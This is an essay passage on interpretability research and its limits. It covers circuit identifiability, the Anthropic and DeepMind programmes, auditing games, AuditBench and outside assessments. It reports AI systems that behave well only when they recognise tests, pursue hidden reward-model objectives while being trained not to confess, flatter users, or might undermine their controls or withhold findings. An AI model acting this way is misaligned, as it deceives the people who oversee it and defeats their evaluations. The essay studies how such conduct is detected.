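When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and 186 stopped only one game. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong still does some general job, such as helping to add, so it would be a mistake to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Other transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them was directly involved in setting it. A method that reduced the whole recording to six signals correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it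 between reading and writing memory, but this explained very little about how the chip computes.

So complete access isn't enough. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest a better reply, that their experiments were too blunt. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they could have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation.

An adder for two binary digits shows the difference. One part gives the units digit, which is the exclusive-or of the inputs, and another gives the carry, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a fault holds the carry at 0, someone who watches only the games might see Donkey Kong fail and the other two run normally, because only Donkey Kong happens to need that carry while it starts. Testing the adder on all four pairs of inputs would show that 1 + 1 now gives 0 instead of 2 and that the other three sums are still right,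 which is nearly enough to identify the broken part.

Language model researchers already work in the second way when they patch activations between two prompts that differ in one respect. Jonas and Kording add that a better theory would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Researchers had that advantage with modular addition but seldom have it with language models. The chip was also an easy case in one way, because its designers had divided it into modules with clear functions, and training doesn't necessarily divide a network like that.

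### The recipe and the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but nobody can describe the trained weights so briefly. They explain why by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to reduce Go to rules as well, but however many they write down, the ones they leave out still matter a great deal.

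Lillicrap and Kording expect anything as capable as a person to resemble Go, because so much of what people know is arbitrary. For example, nobody could work out from general principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Engineers have shrunk image-recognition networks, but Lillicrap and Kording say that it is hard to get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers and that people can't understand the shrunken versions either.

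They also reject the hope for a middle level of description like the gas law. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects from early life. They conclude that "for the moment" people understand networks best through their layout, measure of error and learning rule. This knowledge passes the making test and is useful because an engineer who has it can build a network for a new task.

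They would change their minds if somebody could write a good image recognizer or Go player directly in an "intermediate language", without training it. By that standard, researchers have understood the circuit that closes quotation marks, which a programmer could now write by hand, but not the rest of the model.

The training recipe is compact only if it leaves out the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet. Those photographs take up far more storage than the weights of a typical network trained on them, so the full recipe is longer than the network it produces. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can take in the data as a whole, but without the data their recipe lacks its main ingredient. The 2020 review suggests that trained networks may have shorter descriptions, because only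 certain sets of weights work well and those sets may have something in common.

Arbitrary knowledge doesn't rule out a simple method of using it, either. No rule generates the capitals of the 50 American states, so a complete account of what a model knows about them has to include a list. But the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took from Dallas to Texas to Austin could be much the same for every state. Similarly, anyone can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory without memorizing the directory. Lillicrap and Kording have a strong argument against a short text that contains everything a network knows, but a much weaker one against a short text that explains how the network uses it.

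Builders also can't learn from the training recipe some of the things they most want to know. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised experts even though the fine-tuning recipe was simple.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against explaining networks part by part in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte. That means compressing the model by a factor of about a billion. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

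They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that correctly predicts what a model will do in 99.9% of conversations still fails in 1,000 out of every million. If the model behaves badly only in rare circumstances, all of the bad behaviour could be in those 1,000 conversations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the results so far have been poor, and some of their examples are hard to dismiss:

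- Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different collection of text it responded most strongly to quite another kind.
- A DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components it found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

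They propose working from the top down instead, as meteorologists do when they study storms rather than molecules. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

The point about size applies to explaining everything at once, but someone who wants to know why a model closes brackets wrongly doesn't need a paragraph that could replace the model. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit left out nearly all of the network but still predicted that long nested lists would cause mistakes. Simplicity doesn't always hide exceptions, since this simple explanation led the researchers to an unusual case.

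The objection about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, probably more strongly. As Hofstadter noted, a high-level description is easier to use but does not allow exact prediction. A direction for honesty summarizes many situations and will fail in some of them.

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability research has achieved. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting of interpretability researchers, Potts (2025) described the pace of technical innovation as incredible and said that the number of successes was rising fast, although he had become used to dismissive reactions. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh if scientific results such as induction heads count, but closer to the truth for tools that make a large model safer to use.

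### Too many correct explanations

Even a good explanation of a network may have rivals. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense. When they looked for circuits in their small exclusive-or network and then interpreted the units, they found 85 that worked. They also tried the opposite order:

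1. Write down a procedure that computes the right answer, such as "at least one input is on, and not both".
2. Guess which units hold each intermediate result, such as "both are on".
3. Copy those units' activations from a run on different inputs, and check whether the output changes as the procedure says it should.

This test is demanding because the network has to respond correctly to every such change. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures, and both passed. Together, the two procedures could be matched to the units in 159 ways. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of successful matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful match.

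They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed this task. The whole network must have at least as many if the earlier layers contain any working circuit.

One reply comes from physics. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and people don't conclude from this that mechanics is a mystery.

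However, rival accounts of a network may agree only on the cases that somebody has tested. Researchers can look for an input on which two accounts disagree and try it, but they can't do this for every pair when there are thousands of accounts. Picking the simplest account doesn't reliably decide between them either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They would prefer a stricter rule that requires an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

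Having many circuits for the same behaviour matters most to someone who wants to remove it. Switching off one circuit may change nothing, as with a duplicated hidden unit, or the behaviour may return later through another circuit.

### A brain scan by 2027, or smaller tasks now

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the most ambitious programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, where its safety training is weak, and what it is good and bad at. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. He was willing to bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

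He was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be ignorant of how such systems work. He asked other companies to put more people on the problem. He also wanted the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and suggested using part of that lead to work on interpretability.

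Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei acknowledged in his essay that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott objected to his comparison of interpretability to an MRI scan, which shows which areas of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. Amodei could accept this, because a scan that reliably found problems would be valuable even if it didn't explain them.

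That December, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had given up on complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. Part of the reason was disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Nanda and his colleagues also listed persistent obstacles, including the errors that dictionaries of features leave behind and the way models compensate when an experimenter switches off one of their parts. Models were also increasingly writing long chains of reasoning, using tools and acting on the results, so an explanation of a single step covered less of what they did. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reported that the most ambitious version of the field, which Nanda had once dreamed of, was "probably dead".

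The DeepMind team now starts from a practical goal and picks a task on which it can measure progress. It tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0% because it had become good at recognizing when it was being tested.

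Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the activations they produced as a direction, v, for awareness of being tested. They then ran the tests while changing the model's activations h to

h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more effort to develop, did no better than this one.

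It is a good example of useful partial understanding. The researchers knew very little about how the model recognized a test, but they still found that a reassuring result was wrong. However, 8% isn't necessarily the rate outside the tests. The change only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, which would make the figure too low, and it could also have disturbed the model in other ways, which might make the figure too high. Nanda and his colleagues describe telling these effects apart as a core difficulty of such work.

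One researcher described a drawback of their approach in a comment on the post, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful and would have achieved less if they had worked only on plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another commenter answered that nearly all progress comes in small steps. The DeepMind team doesn't ask others to stop trying for complete explanations. It also allows some research out of curiosity, but after about two weeks somebody has to find a task that tests the result.

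Measurable tasks can also mislead. A lie detector could score perfectly on examples in which the model writes "I should lie now" and miss every lie that the model plans more carefully. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh raises a similar objection and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. This seems too strict, since a score on a well-chosen task can be evidence of understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people in some situation can predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception, and then test it.

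### Searching for a hidden objective

One such task is to find an objective that someone else has secretly trained into a model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing invented quirks of reward models, the separate networks that score a language model's answers during training. One invented quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these quirks, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users.

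Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth failed, and it could only send the model messages and read its replies. In his short account of the experiment, Amodei says that several teams succeeded and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools.

This is encouraging, but the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and the fourth team did not. The training data contained documents that described the quirks, so a team could get a long way by searching text. Nobody can tell from one game how much the weights contributed. A real developer who didn't know about a problem also wouldn't have a set of documents describing it.

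In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much more systematic. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

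The investigator was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, from many openings that a helper AI writes | 58.0% |
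| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| The investigator starts the model's answers for it, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to write something other than a normal reply, where its training not to confess may not apply. None of them looks inside the model. Most of the benefit came from the helper AI, since the same tools did no better than ordinary chat without it.

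Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

Part of the problem was the investigator. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools separately, some produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful results or failed to turn them into a guess. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model of 2026, and a better one might do more with the same features. But the questioning tools also did much worse on the hardest models, so the investigator had no good alternative there.

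AuditBench doesn't test everything Anthropic can do with its own models, but several of its authors work there, and it is a fair indication of progress toward the 2027 goal. A method that reliably detects most problems would have to succeed far more often than the ones AuditBench tested, without being allowed ten guesses, and on models that hide their behaviour better than Llama does. With 2027 only weeks away, the published evidence is far from showing that such a method exists.

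### Outside assessors in 2026

Outside assessors have usually had less access than the three successful teams. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could message the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards, and it could read the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, but METR's list of what it received includes neither weights nor activations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the published account.

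A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence, and for a long task it may be more informative than any graph of features. But models can describe their own methods wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it wrote that it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59. An assessor without access to activations has no independent way to check such a description.

In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

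Two of the projects are mostly about behaviour and the tests that measure it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent examining whether OpenAI's internal tests would catch deception, manipulation and cheating to get a better score. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

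Cammarata and Tigges study neurons at Goodfire, so including the company adds specialists in the insides of networks to the assessment of a leading developer's models. They could examine more than messages, which would help most with Apollo's last question, because a model that plans to undermine its controls might not write the plan down.

Many safety researchers were still disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders the same access as employees, and the researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The limits matter particularly for interpretability, because an assessor who can study activations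 only on agreed questions may never look at the part of the model where an unexpected problem lies. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so if it reports no problems, readers will at least be able to tell whether its search was narrow.

### When an AI supplies the explanation

Other AI systems are doing more and more of this work. They label features, as Amodei describes, because nobody could label 30 million by hand, and in AuditBench one of them ran the whole investigation. AuditBench also tested the activation oracle, a model that answers questions in ordinary language about what another model's activations represent. It was one of the two best interpretability tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

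It shouldn't matter who thinks of an explanation first. Most people who understand how a network adds modulo 113 learned it by reading about it. If an AI reports that a model gives reckless advice because of one feature, the builders can switch that feature off and see whether the advice improves. They can also use the report to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. If the predictions hold, and the builders can make further ones without going back to the AI, they understand that piece of the model as well as if they had worked it out themselves.

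Without such checks, a fluent explanation is worth much less. Yogesh warns that a system that puts activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Small chances of error also add up. If an explanation makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Builders who check only the two or three claims that interest them could easily accept an explanation with an important error.

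Lillicrap and Kording raise a more difficult possibility, that people may never understand some networks but a more intelligent machine might. Such a machine wouldn't have to fit its explanation into Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph. It could keep a gigabyte of notes about a model and answer one question at a time, much as a good engineer answers a manager's questions about a power station. Builders would get useful advice and could perhaps correct the model when it went wrong, but they would be relying on the machine's understanding without necessarily understanding the model themselves.

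They would also have to trust a second network that they hadn't explained. They could measure how often it is wrong by testing it on models in which they had implanted problems, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Haiku. A high score would be good evidence that the network is reliable on problems of the same kinds. It would be weaker evidence if a problem arose by itself during training and nobody had thought to implant it, or if the network had its own reason to withhold what it found.
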